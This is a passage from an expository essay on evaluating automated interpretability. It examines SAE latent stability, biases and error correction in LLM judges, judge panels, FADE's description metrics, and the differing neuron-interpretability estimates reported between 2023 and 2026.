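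However, GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and these dictionaries had only 16,384 latents, so each SAE could have learned a different selection of real token features. Gerasimov and colleagues also show with artificial data that real features can be unstable. When 20 planted features shared a two-dimensional space, each reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, because an SAE can divide such a space in many ways.

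Stability is still useful for comparing model sizes, because stable latents in the trained network contributed much more than unstable ones to the SAE's reconstruction and to the model's predictions. If the larger model's lower score came only from its unstable latents, the SAE would be the most likely cause. A lower score among stable latents would be harder to attribute to the SAE, and the likely causes would then be the explainer, the judge and the complexity of the features.

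## Checking the judge

A judge can lower the larger subject's score by misapplying correct descriptions more often than it does for the smaller subject, even when the test items, the feature finder and the explainer have all worked properly.

### How a correct description loses marks

Suppose a small model has a latent that fires on the word "sodium", and the explainer describes it that way. Any judge can check this description. A larger model has a latent that fires on accounts of people with too little sodium in their blood, and the explainer correctly writes "symptoms of low blood sodium". One of the activating texts is about a marathon runner who drank six litres of water and became confused. A judge that can't connect these details to low sodium will answer that the text doesn't match, and the correct description will get a lower score.

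Judges also make mistakes that have nothing to do with knowledge. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose description was about verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate movement or progression. In one passage, the latent fired on "to close down", but the simulator missed this and predicted activity on "waited" and on the "to" of "to speak". The description's simulation score was 0.04, although a small embedding model, which only compares the description with whole texts, scored 0.74 at separating texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. The explainer is also partly responsible because the description is vague.

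Features from bigger models may cause more of these errors if they require more specialist knowledge, involve more languages or combine more conditions. Puri and colleagues warn that a judge may treat a feature for a concept in English as a feature for the concept itself, but expect the description of the same feature in another language to name the language. A multilingual subject could lose marks this way. There are few direct measurements of how a judge's accuracy changes with the size of the subject, and most of the evidence comes from varying the judge.

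### Measurements on interpretability tasks

Puri and colleagues had several models rate the same texts for how clearly they expressed a described concept, using the three-point scale that FADE's purity score is based on. The descriptions came from Neuronpedia and were of SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the percentage of ratings on which each model matched GPT-4o.

| GPT-4o's rating | Number of texts | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B (4-bit) | GPT-4o mini |
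|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept clearly expressed | 19,716 | 20.9 | 70.3 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 79.3 |
| Concept partly expressed | 24,766 | 22.1 | 9.9 | 14.6 | 31.5 | 44.8 |
| Concept absent | 243,233 | 63.8 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 88.7 | 93.4 |
| "Valid" | – | 8.8 | 72.2 | 82.8 | 88.3 | 88.6 |

On clearly expressed concepts, agreement ranged from 20.9% for the 1B model to 92.6% for the 70B model. Puri and colleagues conclude that models smaller than Llama 3.1 8B are probably not good enough to act as judges. They define the figures in the last row as the share of samples classified correctly, but the 1B model's 8.8% doesn't fit with its 63.8% agreement on by far the largest class. The figure is more likely the share of usable answers, in which case part of the 1B model's problem was failing to answer in the required format.

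This comparison measures agreement with GPT-4o, which can itself be wrong. A judge therefore scores higher if it repeats GPT-4o's mistakes than if it avoids them. This may have helped GPT-4o mini, which comes from the same developer and matched GPT-4o more often than the 70B model did on absent and partly expressed concepts.

High agreement on clear cases also doesn't rule out many false alarms. The 70B model disagreed with GPT-4o on 11.3% of the texts in which GPT-4o found no trace of the concept. That is about 27,500 texts, more than GPT-4o rated as clear. If the 70B model rated most of them as partial, they would drop out of the purity score and do little harm.

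A weak judge has a smaller effect on final scores. When Paulo and colleagues scored the same descriptions with different judges, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with the 8B version lowered the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.70 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.70. The fuzzing score's margin over chance, which is 0.5, shrank by almost a quarter. The simulation score fell from 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.29 with Llama 70B and 0.26 with Llama 8B. The 8B model was also the weakest judge Paulo and Belrose compared on intruder tests.

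Even strong judges disagree on individual features. *From Input to Output*, a 2026 paper on an agent that describes SAE features, used GPT-5.6 Sol to rescore 250 features that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already judged. The two models made the same pass-or-fail decision in 87.1% of cases on one score and 80.4% on another. Changing the judge would therefore reverse up to a fifth of the decisions, although reversals in opposite directions would partly cancel out in an average.

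Van der Ben and colleagues' rewordings also test whether a judge reacts to a description's wording instead of its meaning. Rewording barely changed which latents of Apertus 8B scored well under simulation and detection, both of which had an ICC of 0.93. These ICCs are higher than those for Pythia 160M, so this kind of judge error didn't grow with the size of the subject model. Fuzzing was again the exception, with an ICC of 0.27. The study used the same judge throughout, so its variance shares don't include the effect of changing the judge.

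Paulo and colleagues' results also give a rough test of whether judges favour descriptions from their own model family. When Llama 70B was the judge, its own descriptions scored only about as well as Claude's and a person's, and in simulation the person's scored higher than Llama's (0.36 against 0.29). A strong preference for its own descriptions would probably have shown up here, but we don't know which descriptions were really better.

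### Biases measured on chat answers

Most studies of judge bias use chat answers, which the judge either compares in pairs or grades against a rubric. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% when Gemma 2 was the judge.

In Paulo and colleagues' version of detection, the judge reads five texts at a time rather than choosing between two, but a text's place in the list could still affect the answer. Shuffling the list prevents this from favouring activating or silent texts. But answers that depend on position carry no information about the description, so they pull the score towards chance. If judges rely on position more when they are unsure, which seems plausible, scores for the harder descriptions will fall most.

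Judges also differ from people in the style they prefer. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with human raters on about 27,700 pairs of answers. All three models preferred answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and uncertainty. On academic questions, GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal answers than people did.

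These results suggest that a judge might give higher scores to long, formal descriptions, but they don't suggest the same for broad ones. When broad descriptions do well in detection, it is usually because the non-activating texts were chosen at random.

Judges seem to favor familiar text. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own model family. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of family membership by 61%. The effect itself was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points of extra support, depending on the family.

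Awuni and colleagues measured judges' bias toward their own model families by taking each family's answers and comparing the support they got from different judges. This showed similar biases for Qwen and Yi. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others mostly measures which family writes better answers, and it made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased.

Results differ across other studies on which judges have the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

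In an interpretability test, however, the judge reads only ordinary text and the explainer's description, not anything the subject model wrote. A judge biased towards its own model family would therefore favour explainers from that family. If the same explainer describes both subjects, this bias should raise both scores by similar amounts.

Specialist topics are more worrying for comparisons between sizes. Wedgwood and colleagues report that models and people agreed on about 70% of general pairs, but GPT-5.1 and Reddit users agreed on only about 30% of pairs about academic and legal advice. That is below the 50% expected by chance, so the model and the Reddit users must have applied different standards. For example, GPT-5.1 favored more cautious legal advice. The disagreement reflects a difference in values as much as a failure to understand the subject.

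How far such findings apply here depends on the type of score. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with human raters on questions and answers in eight Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, judges agreed with people only 58% and 66% as well as people agreed with each other. On a criterion with checkable requirements, the figure was 88%. Detection, fuzzing and simulation are closer to the checkable case because they score predictions that can be tested against recorded activations. Rubric ratings are closer to the subjective case, so the biases above should worry us most there.

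### Correcting for known errors

If we know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, we can correct for it. Suppose the judge decides whether each description is good or bad, for example by passing those whose detection score is above a cutoff. Let θ be the true share of good descriptions and p the share that the judge passes. Two numbers describe the judge:

- Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good descriptions that the judge passes.
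- Specificity, q₀, is the share of bad descriptions that the judge fails.

(Tian and colleagues' sensitivity was a property of a latent. This one is a property of the judge.) The judge passes some good descriptions and some bad ones, so

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

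In the following invented example, 70% of the descriptions for each subject model are good, but the judge rates fewer of the good ones as good for the large model.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good descriptions | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Good and passed | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Bad but passed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Observed share passed | 0.66 | 0.52 |
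| Corrected share | 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70 | 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70 |

The observed rate falls from 0.66 to 0.52 with no change in the target, and the correction restores 0.70 for both models.

A similar correction works for detection scores themselves. Now let q₁ be the share of texts fitting the description that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of other texts that it rejects. If these rates don't depend on whether the latent is active, then

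BA(observed) − 0.5 = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × (BA(ideal) − 0.5)

where BA(ideal) is the balanced accuracy of a judge that applies the description exactly as written. With the error rates in the table, a description that deserves 0.90 scores 0.82 for the small model and 0.74 for the large one. Here people label whether a text fits a description, which is easier than deciding whether a description is good.

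### Why each subject needs its own labels

The quantity q₀ + q₁ − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. People have to label a sample to estimate it. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the labelled sample contains a different share of good descriptions from the test sample, but it requires the judge to be equally accurate on both. The judge's accuracy may change when the subject gets bigger, so an estimate from one subject may not hold for a larger one.

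If we apply the small model's error rates to the large model, the large model's corrected share is 0.42/0.80, or 0.525. The apparent fall is then 0.175, larger than the uncorrected fall of 0.14. When both models have the same error rates, the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by J. Since J is less than 1 for any imperfect judge that is better than guessing, the correction always makes the difference bigger, even when there is no real difference.

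Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even worse case in practice. Two judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice exam questions, which have known correct answers. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the results looked very different:

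| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The first two methods ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Using separate error rates avoided that confident mistake, but dividing by a J near zero made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ bases its estimate on the human-labelled answers and uses the judge only to refine it, so a poor judge does less damage. It ranked the correct model higher but overestimated its lead.

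In mathematics, the judges' accuracy was more similar across the two models, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The two models' true accuracies were almost equal, but the correction with shared error rates still placed Gemma behind with high confidence, by 8.9 points when Mistral Large was the judge. So failing to find a difference in J is not enough to justify sharing labels between the models.

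These were exam answers, and J may vary less between sets of feature descriptions. But researchers do apply a judge's error rates to new material without checking that they still hold. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's sensitivity and specificity on comparisons that involved AI-written reviews, then applied them to pairs of human reviews too. It acknowledges that it assumed the rates would be the same for those pairs and did not test this.

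### How many labels this takes

Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share:

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

n is the number of descriptions the judge assessed, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good descriptions that people labelled. In the example above, suppose the judge assesses 500 descriptions per subject model and people label 100 good and 100 bad ones for each. The standard error is 0.039 for the small model and 0.067 for the large one. The corrected difference between the two models is then 0 ± 0.15 (two standard errors), so 400 labels aren't enough to distinguish a worse judge from a real fall of 0.14.

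Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 1,250 labels per subject, even if the judge assessed enough descriptions to make their sampling error negligible. Lee and colleagues mention needing only about 200 labels for an interval shorter than 0.1, but their example has an observed rate of 0.3, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected share is therefore exactly zero, and the interval can only extend upwards. Their intervals for real chat models were between 0.18 and 0.27 long.

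Dividing the labels unevenly helps. In the example, most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's sensitivity, so good descriptions should get more of them. Under a rule of thumb from Lee and colleagues, they would get about two thirds of the labels for the large model. But selecting descriptions by the judge's own verdict biases the estimated error rates.

Sometimes it is better to leave out the judge. If people label 200 randomly chosen descriptions per subject and we count the good ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.09 instead of 0.15. When Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human votes between chatbots, using human labels alone was more precise than correcting the judge's scores for all seven. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that correcting its scores was the better choice.

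### When the labels are wrong

The correction treats human labels as the truth. Suppose 70% of the descriptions are good, and people mislabel 10% of both good and bad descriptions at random. They will then call 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the descriptions good. With enough labels from the same set of descriptions, the corrected share will also be 66% instead of 70%, because the correction replaces the judge's standard with the labellers'. This doesn't harm a comparison if people make the same errors for both subjects.

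But people may also find the large model's features harder. If they reject 20% of the good descriptions of those features instead of 10%, the corrected share for the large model is 0.59, a false drop of 0.07. If they wrongly reject the same technical descriptions as the judge, the judge will look more accurate than it is.

Errors on this scale are realistic. *RouterInterp* (2026), which explains how some language models route tokens to different parts of the network, had two people label each example in the task its judge performed. They agreed on about 81% of labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge agreed with people at least as well, on 86% of labels with a kappa of 0.60, but comparing a judge with human labels can't show that it is much better than those labels. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained annotators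 agreed on only 266 of 400 chat comparisons.

Agreement between annotators also depends on what they are asked. In *From Input to Output*, two annotators agreed on 92.5% of pass-or-fail decisions, but on only 70% of labels for another property of the features. It is therefore worth having two people label every description and reporting their agreement separately for each subject model. If agreement is lower on the large model, the labels need improving before anyone uses them to correct the judge, and specialist features may need labels from specialists.

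Certain cues let Chen's rules do better than the judges without using the descriptions. If the test items contain similar cues, the estimated error rates partly measure how well the judge uses them.

### Panels of judges

A cheaper option is to take a majority vote among several judges. Suppose nine judges each have a sensitivity of 0.7 on the large model's descriptions. If their mistakes are independent, the majority vote identifies 90% of the good descriptions, which matches the single judge's sensitivity on the small model. If all nine fail on the same descriptions, the vote identifies only 70%, and the judges are unanimous on every good description they miss.

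Real panels fall in between. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on a classification task and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

n(effective) = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

for k judges with an average error correlation of ρ. For this panel, it is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 51 in total, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

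*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern: ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when they all agreed. Choosing judges from different model families, or with different prompts or training seeds, did not remove the shared errors. However, Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families.

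Judges can agree with each other even when they all fail to measure what was intended. On one of Mukherjee and colleagues' subjective criteria, the correlation between two judges was 0.356, almost the same as the 0.357 between two people, but the correlation between a judge and a person was only 0.207. The judges applied a consistent standard that differed from people's, and averaging more judges brought the result closer to the judges' standard rather than to people's.

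None of these panels judged feature descriptions, so the exact numbers may not apply to that task. But language models are trained on similar text, and a concept that is rare in that text could easily be difficult for all of them. In the sodium example, nine judges that can't recognize the symptoms will all reject the marathon runner.

A panel is still useful as a warning system. If the judges agree less on the large model's descriptions than on the small model's, at least some of them are probably having more trouble. Their disagreements are also a good place to look for badly applied descriptions. But people should label a random sample as well, because mistakes every judge makes don't show up as disagreements.

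## Checking whether a better description exists

If the test items are sound, the features are real and the judge is competent, then a low score for the larger model means either that the explainer missed a good description or that no good description fits within the budget. Finding one better description would prove that the explainer missed it. Showing that no good description fits is much harder, because a search that finds nothing may just have been a poor search. The best one can do is search in several different ways and see where the score stops rising.

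### Four measures of a description

A single score doesn't show what is wrong with a description, so Puri and colleagues use four in FADE. Two of them, clarity and responsiveness, share a formula:

G = |2P − 1|

P is the share of pairs, across all possible pairs, in which a text that expresses the described concept activates the feature more strongly than a text that doesn't. For an unrelated feature, P is about 0.5 and G is about 0. Because of the absolute value, neurons that respond to a concept by going strongly negative also get credit.

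The two measures differ in where the texts come from. Clarity compares texts written to fit the description with random texts from an ordinary corpus. For responsiveness, all the texts are real. Some come from the top of the feature's activation range and some from lower down, and the judge rates how clearly each expresses the concept. Purity uses the same ratings but computes the average precision:

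AP = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

We go down the list of texts from strongest activation to weakest. At point j, rⱼ is the fraction of all texts expressing the concept that we have found so far, and pⱼ is the fraction of texts seen so far that express it. Purity falls when texts about something else are near the top of the list.

Faithfulness is about the feature's effect on the output. The subject model continues random texts while one sets the feature's activation to various strengths, and the judge checks which continuations express the concept. If R₀ is the share that do so with the feature switched off, and R(max) is the highest share at any strength, then

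F = max(R(max) − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the feature off and in 28% at the best strength, F is 0.18/0.90, or 0.2.

One of Puri and colleagues' examples is a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", which the explainer described as "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because real texts that activate the feature contain the word. Clarity was low because a language model given only the word "belt" will mostly write about clothing, which does not activate the feature. The explainer missed the idiom, so a better description is easy to write.

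Other mistakes leave other patterns. Suppose the judge has rated 100 texts for each of two features. The first feature has two unrelated meanings, and its description covers only one. Ten texts fit the description and activate the feature, but ten texts with the other meaning activate it more strongly. The second feature has a description that is twice as broad as it should be. Twenty texts fit the description, the feature fires on ten of them, and it fires on nothing else. If ties count half, the scores are roughly these:

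| Problem with the description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers one of two meanings | Near 1 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Twice too broad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Right word, wrong idiom ("belt") | Low | High | High |

I invented the cases in the first two rows, but they agree with the real ones. Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature whose description captured its main concept, but its low purity showed that it had other meanings too. Another feature's description was too broad, and both responsiveness and purity were low.

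The "belt" pattern seems to be common among SAE latents. In Gemma 2 2B, latents had lower average clarity than neurons (0.57 against 0.67) but higher responsiveness (0.78 against 0.74) and purity (0.69 against 0.61). Puri and colleagues found a cluster of latents with low clarity and moderate to high scores on the other two measures. The descriptions of these latents came close to the concept but weren't precise enough to produce texts that activate them. This is an explainer gap, but a clarity score alone would make the latents look hard to interpret.

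Low clarity can also come from the feature finder. The low-sensitivity latents that Tian and colleagues found would fail to activate on many newly written texts even if their descriptions were perfect. Low faithfulness is weak evidence against a description. Neurons averaged only about 0.01, perhaps because one neuron has little influence on what the model writes. The measure also can't detect a feature that suppresses a concept.

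### Stronger explainers and more evidence

The obvious first step is to give the explainer more help. Puri and colleagues changed one part of their pipeline at a time and described SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B again:

| Change | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o instead of Llama 3.3 70B as explainer | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| 20 worked examples in the prompt instead of none | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
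| 50 activating texts instead of 5 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| Activation strengths as numbers instead of delimiters | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.72 |

Every change helped a little. Worked examples, which are easy to add, raised clarity about as much as the better explainer did. The latents were the same throughout, so the lower-scoring descriptions were not the best possible. The gains are not much smaller than the 0.11 drop in clarity that Puri and colleagues found when they moved to an SAE with four times as many latents. A drop of that size between two subject models could therefore shrink considerably with a better prompt.

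That work has to be equal for both models. Puri and colleagues tuned their prompts on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and neurons in that layer got the highest clarity (0.67) of the four layers they tested. They acknowledge that the tuning may be responsible. Developing a pipeline on a small model and then running it on a large one risks the same bias. Layer 12 had the lowest clarity (0.44). They examined 50 randomly chosen neurons from it by hand and found them highly polysemantic, which makes it more likely that the layer really is harder to describe.

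Another option is to show the explainer weaker activations as well as the strongest ones, which can make a description better or worse. In the examples from Paulo and colleagues, it improved the description of the latent for buffers and ruined the one for leftovers. It is therefore sensible to write one description from the strongest activations alone and another from the mixed sample, then keep the better one.

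If the scores suggest that a neuron has several meanings, a single phrase can't describe it adequately, however good the explainer is. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a group of language-model agents to split a neuron's activating texts into components and write a separate explanation for each. The goal for each component is the explanation that best predicts the neuron's activation on held-out data from that component. Splitting must count against the description budget, because with enough components, each one contains a single kind of text and is trivial to explain.

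### Revision and experiments

An explainer that sees only activating texts has no evidence of where its description is too broad. To fix this, test the description and give the explainer the errors so it can revise. With the earlier description "forms of the word 'charge'", the counterexample about charging a phone would lead the explainer to restrict the description to accusations, and the text about an indictment would lead it to include other words for accusations.

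Most work that tests descriptions this way is on vision models, where one can edit the input. *LINE* (2026) iteratively proposes descriptions for a vision neuron, then uses an image generator to remove the described object while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. Removing the volcano from one picture and the steam train from another reduced the activation of the neuron with each label to near zero. This rules out the possibility that the "volcano" neuron actually responds to the bare mountainsides around volcanoes, a mistake that no collection of activating pictures can exclude.

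*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) starts from a guessed concept, builds inputs that contain it and checks how the neuron responds. The paper criticises earlier methods for concentrating on the inputs that activate a neuron most. These methods include MAIA, an agent that runs its own series of experiments on vision neurons. Even if a neuron has no well-defined function, its top inputs will still look like evidence for one.

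All such searches tend to overstate the score of the best description they find, because it is chosen partly by luck. Suppose several candidate descriptions are equally good, and each one's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of five will then score about 0.06 above its true level, and the best of 20 about 0.09. A longer search on the large model would therefore appear to recover part of the fall even if it had found nothing better. Researchers can avoid this by giving both subjects the same number of attempts and scoring the winning descriptions on texts not used in the search.

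### Describing what a feature does

When a feature's effect on the output is simpler than its inputs, as with the "reputation" latent, one can describe the effect. One way that takes little compute is to multiply the feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns internal vectors into scores for the next token, and list the tokens the feature promotes. Puri and colleagues compared four kinds of description and found that this kind had the highest faithfulness, 0.29 against 0.21 for their own input-based descriptions. It also had the lowest clarity, 0.38 against 0.57, because the promoted tokens don't show what activates the feature. They also cite earlier work in which descriptions based on both inputs and outputs were more accurate than those based on inputs alone.

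Looking only at a neuron's inputs can miss a simpler description based on its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both after a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and after one about the author of the fourth Gospel. From the inputs, the neuron seems to have two unrelated functions, and the automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. Describing the neuron by its output, as "adds 'John'", covers both cases.

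Shone and Dunlap, who did this work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, argue that neurons have a simple output by construction. An MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). Context determines whether and how strongly the neuron adds the vector, but can't change its direction except to reverse it.

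Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the J-lens, a technique for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They conclude that the usual complaint about neurons, that they fire on unrelated inputs, matters less than it seems. But the J-lens detects concepts the model can verbalise, so it may be poor at finding contributions that have no word, and the 1% figure could leave out some of the hardest cases.

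### Neurons in 2023 and 2026

Neurons are the best test of whether a low interpretability score can be misleading about its target, because researchers once had good reason to give up on them. Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls that only about 1.7% of neurons looked interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric because the human rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

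*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) gives a very different estimate for Qwen3-32B. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7% had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

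Much of the change comes from what Cammarata counts as related. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then expanded during training to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. The finished neuron's inputs look like an arbitrary mixture to anyone who doesn't know this history, which connects them as branches of one idea. A judge's score for the neuron would depend on how much of that history fits in the description.

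Better tools also helped find better descriptions. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in many of the odd cases the next word was "boat". The original tool missed this because it used only the preceding text, so the low grade was caused by the method.

The image models are more directly relevant to size. When Cammarata and others first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, and superposition became the leading explanation. Cammarata now blames faults in the network's architecture. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly legible. The small networks had a general neuron for cars, and larger ones had neurons for particular kinds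 of car.

If language models behave the same way, a bigger model's neurons would still have functions that can be described, but narrower ones. "The front of a 1950s convertible" is a longer description than "car", so with a fixed limit on description length, scores could fall a little even if the model were fully interpretable.

### How Goodfire tested its descriptions

Cammarata calls the essay informal and warns against relying on the exact percentage. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations in each pass raised its loss by only 2.9%.

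They then had research agents experiment on each neuron and write a description of it. In one of three tests of the descriptions, a judge that read the description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with random text as the comparison. In another, texts written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is the same kind of evidence as FADE's clarity metric.

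The remaining test removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and put simulated activations in its place to repair the damage. The simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if removal raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible repair lowered it by 8, the simulations would lower it by about 5.8. Unlike a correlation, the test gives more weight to errors that affect the model's behaviour.

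These results are strong evidence that useful descriptions of neurons exist in a modern model. But the 95% figure comes from a comparison with random text, and earlier examples showed that a description that is much too broad can pass such a test. The texts written from the descriptions also succeeded, which is some reassurance because the "belt" description would have failed that test. Their success still doesn't show that every text fitting a description activates the neuron.

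### Why 1.7% and 90% are not one series

It is tempting to read these figures as progress from 1.7% to 90%. They measure different things:

| Work | What it counts | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Neurons | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles | One main job, with related offshoots allowed | About 90% |
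| Tigges and colleagues | Judgements about passages | Correct prediction of firing, against random text | 95% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Damage from removing neurons | Repaired by simulated activations | 73% of what was restorable |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled contributions | Two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately can change the result even when the descriptions are no better. Suppose every neuron in a model has one meaning when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. Every pole then has a single meaning, even though no neuron does. This matters for the gated neurons of recent models, which can go strongly negative, but hardly at all for GPT-2, whose activation function keeps negative values close to zero.

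The answer also depends on which activations are counted. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd, and their simulation result applies to that high-activation range. Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation one counts. In the samples examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and his associates, and whether those belong to "one job" is a matter of taste.

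Concentrating on strong activations is reasonable if they account for most of a neuron's effect. But the 2023 simulation scoring also used random text, where weak activations are common. Measuring how much of the improvement comes from the tools would require running the 2026 procedure on GPT-2 XL and the 2023 procedure on Qwen3-32B. Without those runs, the improvement could be due to cleaner neurons in the newer model, as Cammarata argues happened with image models after changes to their architecture.

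Published objections focus on how far the results generalise. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that the results depend on the texts Goodfire used. A useful explanation should predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations and tell us more than reading the prompt would. The post suggests testing on harder material, such as random patterns the model must learn within the prompt, gibberish, system prompts and jailbreaks.

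The other objection directly concerns size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to stop their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number grew from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron were just as easy to describe in the larger model, explaining a single prediction could take about twenty times as many descriptions.

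This doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate, because how many neurons a model needs is a separate question from whether each neuron has one job. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% figure with a labelling study. They also found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. They haven't checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

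So the low scores of 2023 were a poor guide to whether neurons can be understood, though nobody has measured how poor. The fall in scores with model size in that study may also be a poor guide, because the tools used missed a great deal and may have missed more in the bigger models.

### An explainer that grows with the subject

If the explainer stays the same as the subject model gets larger, it may no longer be able to explain the subject well. One way to avoid this is to build the explainer from the subject. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this with two copies of the subject model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of one of its input tokens and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, uses the description to approximate the vector.

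Each description here covers the whole state of the residual stream at one token, rather than a single feature, and can be several hundred tokens long. This removes the need for an SAE, but it also means that the score isn't comparable with the scores for features.

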